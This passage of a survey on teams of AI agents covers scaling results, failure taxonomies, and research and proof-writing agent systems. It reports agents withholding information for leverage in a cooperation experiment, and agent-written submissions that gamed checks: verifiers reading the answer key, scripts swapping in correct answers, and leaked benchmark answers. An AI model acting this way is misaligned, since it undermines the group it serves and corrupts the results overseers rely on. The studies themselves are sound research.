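More than half of the gain in the last row comes from one program. At equal cost, the teams did no better than a single agent on either benchmark.

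Teams helped more on ProgramBench's hard tasks, but the advantage shrank from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol often stopped after a few of its own checks had passed. Adding a one-sentence instruction to explore the original program before writing any code raised its score by 6.7 points and its cost by 50%, while the team cost nearly four times as much as the single agent. GPT-6.1 Sol works longer before it stops, which leaves less for subagents to add.

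#### Longer runs

Lyu and colleagues also kept agents working for many hours on three hard tasks. At equal cost, the team finished clearly ahead of the single agent on one task, a program that displays differences between files. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the single agent put all 7,728 lines of that program in one file, while the team divided its code into 22 files. The team finished behind on the Solidity compiler, and the difference on the third task was too small to rule out chance.

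Long sessions can slow an agent's progress because it keeps making small changes to the same code. Clearing the agent's conversation every three hours sped up progress at first in all six comparisons, but usually didn't clearly raise the final score. Subagents get the same benefit because they start with an empty conversation. A lone agent that restarts regularly would therefore be a stronger baseline for Agensh than one that works in a single six-hour session.

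#### Which workers to add

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for an efficient team size by having teams of one to 32 agents build eight web applications. Token use per agent was usually lowest in teams of about eight, but total token use rose with every increase in team size. This part of the study also didn't measure the quality of the applications, so the results don't show that eight agents is the best team size.

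*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) measured quality on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. In each team, a lead agent assigned work to worker agents and combined the results. When all the agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, teams scored higher than one agent but cost three to seven times as much, and most also took longer.

Samway and colleagues then gave a Sol lead two to 16 workers running Luna, a much cheaper model, and assigned the workers to one stage of the project. Adding workers to write or check code stopped improving the result beyond four workers. Workers that helped with planning remained useful up to 16, the largest number tested. With two of them, the team scored 3.2% higher than one Sol agent, and with 16 it scored 7.1% higher. These planners ran the original program in different ways and told the lead how it behaved, so each could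 add new information. Extra programmers split the code into more files for the lead to combine. Agensh workers merge their own code, which may be one reason larger Agensh teams kept improving.

The best use of workers also depended on the project. Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rebuild Python libraries, supplies the file layout and tests, so much of the planning is already done. Workers helped most there by writing code.

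## Analyses of how agent teams fail

Designers cannot tell from a low score which part of a team to repair, so researchers read the logs of failed runs and sort the failures into a list of types, called a failure taxonomy.

### How researchers build a taxonomy

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built what they describe as the first taxonomy of multi-agent failures based on real runs. They started with 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each. A trace is a full record of a team's messages, tool calls and results. Annotators started without categories, described each failure they noticed, grouped similar descriptions, and continued until new traces revealed no new kinds of failure.

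They then had to check that different people would apply the categories in the same way. Three annotators labelled small samples independently, discussed their disagreements, rewrote the definitions and tried again. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often two annotators agree, and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. Suppose each annotator marks a certain failure in 10% of traces and they agree on 95% of traces. If they marked traces at random at that rate, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them, so kappa is 0.13/0.18, or 0.72. The actual annotators averaged 0.88, which is very high. This shows that the definitions are clear, at least to people who helped write them, but annotators who agree on a label can both be wrong about what caused the failure.

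Labelling every trace by hand would have taken too long, so Cemri and colleagues gave the definitions and some examples to OpenAI's o1 model. Its labels agreed with human labels with a kappa of 0.77, and it missed about a quarter of the failures that people had marked. They used it to extend the collection to 1,642 traces from seven open-source frameworks. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate software companies, HyperAgent repairs code, AppWorld operates everyday apps, AG2 was used mostly for mathematics problems, and Magentic-One and OpenManus are general assistants. The agents ran models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

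### Fourteen failure modes

The final version of the taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three groups. System design accounts for 44.2% of the labels, inter-agent misalignment for 32.3% and verification for 23.5%.

| Group | Failure mode | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| System design | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| System design | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
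| System design | Losing earlier conversation | 2.8% |
| System design | Disobeying the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment | Acting against one's own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| Misalignment | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| Misalignment | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| Misalignment | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| Misalignment | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
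| Misalignment | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Verification | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| Verification | Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| Verification | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

ChatDev's attempts to write a chess game illustrate two of the groups. The task required moves in standard notation, such as Qd4, but the agents wrote a program that took board coordinates as input, which is a system design failure. The checking agent later confirmed that the code compiled but did not test it against the rules of chess, which is a verification failure.

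The percentages are shares of all labels, so the first row does not mean that 15.7% of runs contained repeated steps. They also depend on which runs the researchers collected. In an earlier version of the paper, the three groups' shares were 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%.

Most of these failures can also occur with a lone agent, which may repeat steps, misread a task or skip a test. Even in the misalignment group, the most common failure is an agent not doing what its own reasoning called for. The two failures that clearly need a second agent, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, make up less than 3% of the labels. Annotators may undercount withholding, though, because they must notice what an agent knew and left out.

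A taxonomy also cannot show how often agent teams fail in general use, because researchers choose which frameworks and tasks to include. It cannot show how failures increase with the number of agents either. ChatDev and AG2 have teams of different sizes, but their prompts, tools and tasks also differ. To measure the effect of size, researchers would need to label runs of the same team with, for example, two, eight and 32 agents.

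### Testing repairs

If the labels identify causes, fixing the labelled problems should raise scores. Cemri and colleagues tried two kinds of repair on ChatDev and AG2. The first changed only the instructions, clarifying which roles could end a discussion in ChatDev and adding a step for checking the answer in AG2. The second changed the team's structure. ChatDev's work could go back for revision until the agent acting as chief technology officer approved it, and AG2 had separate agents for solving, coding and verifying.

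| System and test | Original | New instructions | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, small programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, short functions | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4, maths | 84.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, maths | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |

The largest gain, 15.6 percentage points, is less certain than it looks because it represents only five more successful programs. The scores in the first row correspond to 8, 11 and 13 successes out of 32, so most programs still failed under the new structure. Some of the gain may also come from the extra computation allowed by sending work back for revision.

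### How one error reaches the final result

An AppWorld trace in Cemri and colleagues' collection shows misalignment between agents and how one omission can ruin a whole task. In the trace, a supervisor had to work with an agent that operated a phone app.

1. The phone agent had access to the app's documentation, which specified the format of the username.
2. It did not tell the supervisor about the format.
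3. The supervisor supplied a username in the wrong format and did not ask what the app required.
4. The login failed, and further attempts repeated the mistake.
5. The supervisor gave up, so the task failed.

The login errors made this problem visible, but in a case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), nothing alerted the team. A chain of agents had to estimate a probability, and an early stage passed on evidence with little substance. The later stages did not check it, and the chain produced a confident forecast.

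*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on agent teams, describes four ways such handovers fail. The information may be incomplete, it may be corrupted, the agents may use the same name for different things, or the receiving agent may be unable to do what the task requires.

Whether a longer chain of agents performs worse depends partly on what each agent receives. In a hypothetical example, the first of five agents copies a wrong figure from a document. If the other four also see the document and each has an independent 30% chance of catching the mistake, it reaches the final answer with probability 0.7⁴, or about 24%. If the first agent passes on only the figure, the others have nothing to check it against, and the mistake may survive however many agents follow.

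### Finding the responsible agent and step

In the phone-app case, either agent could have prevented the failure, so it is unclear which one to blame. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and continuing correctly from there, would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, they choose the earliest. Under this rule, the phone agent's omission is decisive, although the supervisor could also have solved the problem by asking a question.

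Zhang and colleagues' Who&When collection contains 184 labelled failures from 127 systems. Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgements. Zhang's team tested three ways for GPT-4o to find the decisive mistake. It read the whole log at once, judged one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. The table averages results for automatically generated and hand-built systems, with and without access to the correct answer.

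| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 21% | 12% |
| Whole log at once | 54% | 9% |
| One step at a time | 32% | 14% |
| Repeated halving | 41% | 14% |

Reading the whole log helped GPT-4o identify the agent that made the decisive error, but it identified the decisive step less accurately than random guessing. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps. Across the Magentic-One logs, however, every method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of decisive errors, which would help a designer decide what to improve first.

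Newer judge models do better with the same one-step-at-a-time method. In *ReCast* (2026), three of them found the exact step in 30% to 32% of logs from generated systems and 17% to 21% of logs from hand-built ones. *DeFA* (2026) reports 27% for both kinds together, or 61% when guesses within three steps count as correct. That margin is generous for the generated systems, whose logs have at most ten steps. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), AgenTracer, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for this task, was more accurate than larger models on Who&When.

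These scores need a suitable baseline, because a program can score well by always guessing an early step if decisive mistakes tend to occur near the start of a log. *Structural Baselines Matter* measures the gain over a guess based only on position. Accuracy also varies widely between collections of logs. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), the one-step-at-a-time method found between 4% and 44% of decisive steps, depending on the judge and the logs.

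### A 2026 taxonomy of failed debates

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy built from 3,211 failed debates about medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other subjects. The teams typically had three, five or seven agents and ran open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. A language model did most of the labelling, and people checked a sample of 200 debates. Before seeing the taxonomy, they described the failures in their own words, and 93% of those failures fitted one of its detailed categories.

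Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 debates that ended with the right answer, and 91% of them contained at least one error. An error in a failed run therefore did not necessarily cause the failure. The table compares some of the errors in successful and failed debates.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning or misunderstanding | 35% | 35% |
| Poor use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
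| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong interpretation after a correction | 8% | 60% |

They conclude that successful teams also make mistakes but recover from them. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the model labelling the successful debates was not told how they had ended, whereas the instructions for labelling the failed ones presupposed a failure. Some categories are also partly circular, since a team that starts with a wrong answer and never corrects it has, almost by definition, failed to recover.

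After agents agreed too early, they later ignored a tool's result in 11.6% of debates, 2.8 times the rate in comparable debates. They ignored a correction in 16.5%, 1.6 times the usual rate. Early agreement may make agents less likely to use new evidence, although a difficult question could also cause both the early agreement and the later errors.

### Withholding information when sharing is free

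Logs rarely show whether an agent failed to help because it could not or because it chose not to. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment designed to distinguish the two. Ten copies of a model work for 20 rounds, with 100 pieces of information distributed among them. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four specific pieces. A public directory lists which agent holds each piece.

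On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send copies and submit finished tasks, with no limit on actions. There is no penalty for sending, and the sender keeps its own copy. An agent earns individual revenue only from the tasks it submits, but every agent's instructions are to maximise the group's revenue, so each should send whatever the others request. A simple program that always does this completes 204 tasks.

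Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When requests were automatic, the agents mainly had to decide whether to share. When replies were automatic, they only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. The table gives output as a percentage of the simple program's output.

| Model | Normal | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
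| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but was poor at requesting it and at submitting tasks. OpenAI's o3 did almost perfectly when it received everything it asked for, so it understood the job, but its agents often held information back. Of their private notes, 39% mentioned withholding, gaining leverage or putting their own tasks first. In one note, an agent called some information "a great bargaining chip", although holding it back could only reduce the group's revenue.

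The evidence that o3-mini deliberately withheld information is weaker. Only 0.1% of its notes contained such language, and it normally answered about 95% of requests. Unwillingness to share does not explain why its output fell by two thirds when requests became automatic, because the same agents had shared readily when their teammates chose what to request. They also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which they had all the pieces, down from 95%. The automatic messages may have confused them.

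Across the eight models tested, general capability had no clear relationship with output (correlation 0.16), although the paper's title suggests that more capable models cooperate less.

#### From ten agents to twenty

Yadav and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 agents. They report that the total number of tasks completed by the o3-mini team rose from 102.8 to 187.0, while its pipeline efficiency fell from 95.4% to 46.8%. Pipeline efficiency is the share of feasible tasks that agents submit, where a task is feasible once its owner has all four pieces.

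The apparent collapse in efficiency seems to reflect a change in how it was calculated. The 46.8% is 187 divided by 400, which is roughly the most tasks that 20 agents could complete. Dividing by 400 reproduces the reported 20-agent figure for all eight models. Calculated the same way, with a maximum of 200 tasks for ten agents, efficiency falls from 51.4% with ten agents to 46.8% with 20. Output per agent shows the effect of doubling the team more directly.

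| Model | Total, 10 agents | Total, 20 agents | Per agent, 10 | Per agent, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 292.6 | 16.1 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 203.6 | 13.2 | 10.2 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 187.0 | 10.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.4 | 81.6 | 8.4 | 4.1 |
| o3 | 34.4 | 73.4 | 3.4 | 3.7 |

Doubling the team raised o3-mini's total output by 82%, so its output per agent fell slightly. Output per agent fell more for Claude Sonnet 4. DeepSeek-R1's total output did not rise, although its totals have margins of error of more than 30 tasks.

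### Model, harness or team size

Changing one part of a system while keeping the rest fixed is a better way to find causes than labelling failures. When Yadav and colleagues changed only the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed nearly five times as many tasks as o3.

Changes to the harness also had large effects. Adding three short rules (request what you need, send what others request, and submit finished tasks immediately) doubled GPT-5-mini's output. A small bonus for each piece shared, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled o3's output. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, giving agents a way to retrieve evidence cut the failure rate on questions that combine several facts from 75% to 36%. A lone agent would probably benefit from retrieval too, so that result is weak evidence about teamwork.

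Some failures depend on both the model and the harness. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse with a small Qwen model. AgentVerse requires agents to write their output in a strict format, and on two of the three tests, more than half of the failures were formatting errors. A better model might have followed the format, and a more tolerant harness might have accepted the output anyway.

Team size had less effect over the ranges tested. In Pitre and colleagues' study, teams of seven agents did not fail significantly less often than teams of three. Reasoning errors became less common, but the share of debates in which the group overrode a correct minority rose from 11% to 18%. The larger teams often added different models, so size may not be the only reason for that change.

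Larger teams can expose harness weaknesses that barely affect small teams, such as the single lock on Cursor's shared task file.

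## Research systems with assigned roles and shared review

Designers of research systems have some agents judge what others produce, often using the same model with different instructions for both roles. They do this because part of a research team's job is to decide which question to ask and what would count as an answer, so the team often has no test comparable to running a program to see whether a code change worked.

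### Dividing a research project

*Clarus* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system for coordinating research agents, divides the work from idea to paper into six phases. A project might test, for example, whether small models learn arithmetic better from short examples than from long ones.

1. *Explore.* Agents search the literature for a promising question.
2. *Ground.* They compare the question with earlier work and check that suitable data exist.
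3. *Design.* They state a hypothesis and plan the experiments.
4. *Realize.* They write the code and reproduce an earlier result as a baseline.
5. *Experiment.* They run the plan and work out whether a failure came from the code, the settings or the idea.
6. *Compose.* They write the paper and attach the evidence.

Each phase needs the results of the one before, so extra agents speed up a single project mainly within a phase, for example by running forty literature searches at once. A large number of agents is easier to keep busy on many separate projects than on one.

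Agents usually criticize work when it passes from one phase to the next. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a physics laboratory in which several agents independently propose questions. An agent acting as principal investigator then assesses each proposal for novelty, logic, significance and feasibility. Other agents handle the theory and computational checks, and a safety agent must approve each experiment before it starts.

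A reviewing agent is useful only if it catches what the agent doing the work missed. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, a newsletter on AI in science, summarises one team's account of a protein design competition. The team reported that a separate reviewing agent helped but could not guarantee correct work because the agents shared assumptions. The Station, the system in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), is designed to keep its agents different. It runs six agents from three model families, with roles such as "analytical" or "creative". A new agent spends its first 20 time steps without contact with the others.

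### Web research with a lead agent

Anthropic's June 2025 account of Claude's Research feature describes a lead agent that coordinates subagents searching in parallel. Another agent then adds citations to the combined report. In one example, the agents had to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while a single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

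On Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 working alone. According to Anthropic, such teams typically used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many tokens as one agent.

Anthropic also reported that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. This suggests that the team did better largely because it read more, and Anthropic drew much the same conclusion. However, Anthropic measured the team's gain on a different test, so the 80% figure doesn't show how much of that gain came from tokens. On a test related to BrowseComp, Kim and colleagues tried to give teams and a single agent equal budgets, and their best team won by only three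 points. Anthropic did not report results for a single agent with as many tokens as the team. Such an agent might have run out of room in its context window, in which case separate contexts would be a real advantage of the team.

### Ideas tested in the laboratory

The Virtual Lab, from Stanford and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, is organized like an academic research group. An agent acting as principal investigator leads specialist agents in immunology, machine learning and computational biology, and a critic agent looks for mistakes. They hold group meetings on the main decisions and individual meetings on specific tasks. A human researcher sets the agenda.

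In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, Swanson and colleagues had agents design nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, to bind to recent variants of the virus that causes Covid-19. The agents chose to modify four known nanobodies instead of starting from nothing, and they combined three existing protein-modelling programs to do it. People then made and tested 92 designs. Two bound better to a recent variant and still bound to the original virus.

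These tests show that the designs worked, but the full team produced all 92 of them. To find out what the meetings and the critic contributed, the researchers would have needed to test a second batch designed by a single agent with the same three programs.

Google's AI co-scientist relies more heavily on ranking. Its agents propose hypotheses, review them, compare them in pairs and improve the winners. The comparisons produce Elo ratings, the system that chess players use, in which a hypothesis with a lead of d points should win with probability

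1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A hypothesis rated 200 points above another wins about 76% of their comparisons. Google found that the ratings of the best hypotheses kept rising as the system used more computation. This test varied computation, not the number of agents, and the system's own model decided which hypothesis won each comparison. Google partly addressed the problem of the model judging its own work by applying the same ratings to science questions with known answers. Higher-rated answers were more often correct.

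Laboratory work supported some of the hypotheses. Several existing drugs that the system suggested for leukaemia slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish. Its explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria matched a result that researchers at Imperial College London had found but not yet published. These results are good evidence that the system can produce useful hypotheses, but they don't show that it needed a tournament or specialised agents to do so.

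### Many agents searching large datasets

Another way to use many agents is to give each one a small part of a large dataset. PerturbAI, a biotechnology company, had built an atlas of what happens in the brain when particular genes stop working. The atlas covers 1,947 disease-associated genes and more than 7.7 million cells from 74 mice, according to *PerturbAI emerges from stealth with an atlas full of data* (Orelli, 2026). In the project that OpenAI announced in October 2026 with PerturbAI and Scripps Research, 1,946 agents worked through these results in 32 minutes.

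According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI联手PerturbAI*, 2026), agents divided the work of analysing how cells had responded, searching the scientific literature and connecting the two. The system then merged their findings into a "reasoning atlas" that links genes, cell responses, earlier studies and possible mechanisms. One lead concerned the gene Dctn1. Disrupting it increased the activity of genes involved in making cholesterol, which might connect cholesterol transport with the death of brain cells. The analysis confirmed none of its proposed mechanisms, and EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) reports that the researchers said experiments would have to test this idea.

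The researchers estimated that a person would need months to a year for the same work, but they based this on assumed reading times and did not time anyone. They also compared the team with a single agent by having biologists read 20 pairs of reports without knowing which system had written which. In 60 judgements, the biologists preferred the team's report 45 times, the single agent's 10 times, and neither 5 times.

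The single agent evidently read much less than the team. In the largest workload, it cited 11 sources and the team cited more than 700. If all 1,946 agents ran for the full 32 minutes, the team used more than 1,000 agent-hours, which would take one agent about six weeks. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of more agents from the effect of more computation. Preference is also an imperfect measure of quality, since a report with more references may look more convincing even if its explanation is wrong.

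*AI新药摸到返老还童门槛？*, an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (2026), describes a similar search in which Anthropic used 950 agents to look for unusual systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In 21 hours the agents collected more than 200,000 of these enzymes, selected 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20. While examining one candidate, an agent found a long row of evenly spaced repeats in the nearby DNA. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes.

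Researchers already knew the enzyme but had overlooked the repeats and a neighbouring gene. Anthropic's scientists then showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce short RNAs, as they do in CRISPR. Nobody yet knows what the system does or whether it can cut DNA. The agents used 210 million tokens, or about 220,000 each, which is a modest amount for one agent. A smaller team could presumably have done the same search more slowly, because each enzyme can be examined independently.

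The Virtual Biotech combines this kind of division with assigned roles. According to Stanford's page *The Virtual Biotech*, which describes work now published in *Science*, a virtual chief scientific officer delegates questions to specialists, and a reviewer can ask for more analysis. For one study the system used data from 55,984 clinical trials, and 爱范儿 reports that each agent handled a single trial. The study found that a drug's progress through trials and its rate of side effects were related to how specific its target is to particular cell types. This pattern comes from past data, and new trials would have to test it.

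### A Society of AI Scientists

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint that Ahmad, Schmidgall and 41 co-authors released in November 2026, describes a community of 936 research agents. Maier (2026) gives a detailed account of it in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over twelve weeks, the agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. The project began with one laboratory, grew to five and ended with 35, all under human operators. The operators chose the topics and provided hardware and money, but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers.

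About two thirds of the agents ran Claude models. The agents posted their studies to a shared server and exchanged around 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had set up themselves. Most experiments trained or examined open language models with at most 14 billion parameters, which kept the work small enough for other agents to repeat. A ledger linked 1.92 million numbers in the studies, about 2,000 per study, to the files they came from.

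#### Checking claims by running code

Agents checked headline results by recalculating them from the saved files, and reproduced every claim they tested. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours.

Recalculating a number shows that the author reported it correctly, but the experiment behind it may still be faulty. The agents' journal found such faults by reading code. When its reviewers stopped because their credit had run out, the agent editor examined the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes:

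- a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key
- a prompt gave the model the very functions it was supposed to discover
- a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer

Less than two minutes after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, the submission's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer significantly better than chance.

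#### Review from the text alone

The journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Reviewers who saw only the text of a paper were much less reliable than the editor who read the code. In a test with 16 flawed drafts and their corrected versions, the reviewers caught the flaw in 11 of the flawed drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected ones. Only 11 of their 21 objections were therefore justified, barely better than chance. The corrected versions disclosed the limitation, but the reviewers could not tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one.

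The reviewers' criticisms were still useful as suggestions for what to test. A guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Major criticisms overturned the paper's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones did so in 24 of 120. The reviewers could evidently tell serious problems from small ones to some extent, but the scripts had to be run to find out which major criticisms were right.

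Agents also struggled to interpret correct numbers. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that no effect existed, although a small experiment can easily miss a real one. In one case, agents plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded server and described them as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

Adding reviewers of the same kind may not solve this problem, because agents running the same models had the same blind spots, as copies of one model do when they vote. Torres also describes MoltJournal, another journal for agents, which draws reviewers from different model families where it can to reduce this overlap.

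#### Rigour and new ideas

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human work but introduced far fewer new concepts. These two findings come from separate comparisons.

In one comparison, two Gemini models rated 202 agent studies and 202 human preprints from the same months without seeing who had written them. The table gives the difference in ratings on a ten-point scale.

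| Quality | Agents' score minus humans' score |
|---|---|
| Making claims that fit the evidence | +2.08 |
| Rigour of experiments | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

The agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Studies from the other 34 laboratories scored slightly below the human papers, but not significantly. The judges read only text, and all 21 text-only judging set-ups the researchers tried elsewhere in the project failed a simple check with scrambled words, so small differences such as the one for novelty deserve little weight.

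The other comparison covered continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. It compared 125 agent studies with 166 human papers accepted by leading conferences in 2025 and 2026. Among the human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agent studies. Some 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agent studies presented a fix that beat the strongest earlier method. Most agents only diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves.

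This comparison is unfair to the agents because the human papers had already passed a selection that favours new ideas, while the agent studies had not. Suppose a conference accepted a quarter of the agent studies, about 31, and always preferred the novel ones. All of the roughly 25 novel studies would get in and make up 81% of those accepted, not far below the human 90%. If the conference instead preferred studies with a winning fix, only about 14 of the 31 would have one, or 45%, compared with 76% of the human papers. Selection could therefore explain much of the gap in novelty, but probably not all of the gap in finding solutions.

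The rules and budgets may explain some of the rest. Agents earned as much credit for negative results as for positive ones, and only 22.6% of all studies reported support for their main hypothesis. An agent could succeed by documenting a problem carefully, whereas a human author usually needs a solution to have a paper accepted at a conference. Small models and modest budgets also rule out methods that work only at a larger scale, although many academic researchers work under similar limits.

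#### Growth from one laboratory to 35

The number of studies grew with the number of agents, but there is little sign that the studies got better. The strongest results came from the first laboratory, most likely because of its replication procedure. The laboratories also differed in topics and equipment, so the three stages are not a controlled test of the effect of size.

The agents also built on one another's results less than the shared server allowed. Their chains of citations were no longer than if they had cited studies at random. In controlled trials within the project, agents that could see one another's scores clustered around an early leader instead of exploring. This is the "idea basin" that Lattimer and colleagues designed their mathematics teams to avoid. For most purposes, then, the society resembled several hundred projects running side by side. To measure what contact added,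 the researchers would need a second group of agents with the same budget but no contact.

### Deciding which projects to fund

When thousands of agents can propose projects but only a few can run experiments, someone has to choose among the proposals. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes Research City, a system of about ten thousand agents that distributes computation through grants. A human "mayor" announces a topic and a budget, and a few hundred agents who serve as principal investigators each decide whether to apply. Three agents score every proposal separately, asking whether its method supports the claim, whether it is worth the computation and whether it is bold enough. A successful applicant gets a group of about a hundred agents. Other investigators, called skeptics, apply for grants to replicate or refute earlier results and never exchange messages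 with the agents whose work they check.

The mayor's first topic was how to train language models more efficiently. Several laboratories studied "growth", in which a new model starts from a smaller, already trained one. An early paper found a small gain but left open whether to count the computation used to train the small model. Another laboratory rebuilt the experiment, included that computation, and reported that growth reached the same quality with about 30% less computation overall. Other laboratories tested the claim and did not all agree, so the mayor has funded another round to settle it.

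Asaria and colleagues think a central planner might never have chosen to investigate the accounting. They have not yet tested this by giving a planner, or a group of unorganised agents, the same budget. They cite a smaller experiment by other researchers, with 16 agents, in which a network with principal investigators, review panels and reputations produced better and more novel findings than independent agents on the same budget. Of all the systems here, that network has the control that best separates the effect of organisation from that of extra computation, but the experiment cannot show which of the three institutions helped or whether the advantage would last with thousands of agents.

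More agents also mean more proposals to read, and many ideas from language models are near copies. One small call in Research City drew nearly a hundred proposals. Asaria and colleagues cite a study in which only about 200 of 4,000 generated research ideas (5%) were not duplicates.

The same problem appears at the other end of a project. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes agents that took weeks to produce notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers who ran them estimated that a full review would take months. How serious this is depends on the field. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that checking a candidate takes almost no resources in mathematics and program search, so generating large numbers of them is worthwhile. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive,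 and often gives only a partial answer. A laboratory that can test 20 candidates a month gains little if the number of agents proposing them rises from 1,000 to 10,000, unless the larger team is also better at choosing the 20.

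## Mathematical proofs produced by dozens to thousands of agents

Proofs are easiest to check when the agents write them in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. In 2026 several organisations used teams of agents to produce very large Lean proofs, and one team of about 10,000 agents solved a famous open problem.

### Lemmas, placeholders and the checker

The proof of a large theorem depends on many smaller results, called lemmas. In Lean, an agent can state a lemma, leave a placeholder for its proof, and start using it immediately. Suppose theorem C depends on lemma B, and B depends on lemma A. One agent can prove C from B while a second proves B from A and a third proves A. Agents can divide the work this way because each proof needs only the statement of the lemma before it, but they can't do the same with a chain of program edits.

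Agents must first split the theorem into lemmas, but this takes few rounds. If they split every statement into five smaller ones, seven rounds yield more than 30,000 lemmas. After that, the time to finish depends mostly on the hardest single lemma.

The checker also stops errors from spreading. The Fermat proof described below uses 29,511 theorems. If agents got each one right 99.9% of the time and nobody checked them, the chance that all were right would be about one in seven trillion. Lean rejects a proof with a gap in it, so the agent has to fix the gap or try another route. The error rate therefore affects how much work the project takes, not whether the result is true. Agents can still waste time building on a false lemma that nobody has yet tried to prove. In the Fermat project, other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it, which caught several false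 ones early.

Lean cannot check that a statement means what its author intended. For example, a lemma about even primes greater than ten is true whatever it concludes, since no such numbers exist. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to their sources. On the platform it describes, also called Prove2Me, people check the final theorem, its definitions and a few milestone lemmas, while agents add other lemmas without review. A badly worded lemma among the unreviewed ones does no harm, because Lean accepts the final theorem only if the whole proof works.

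#### The queue for merging

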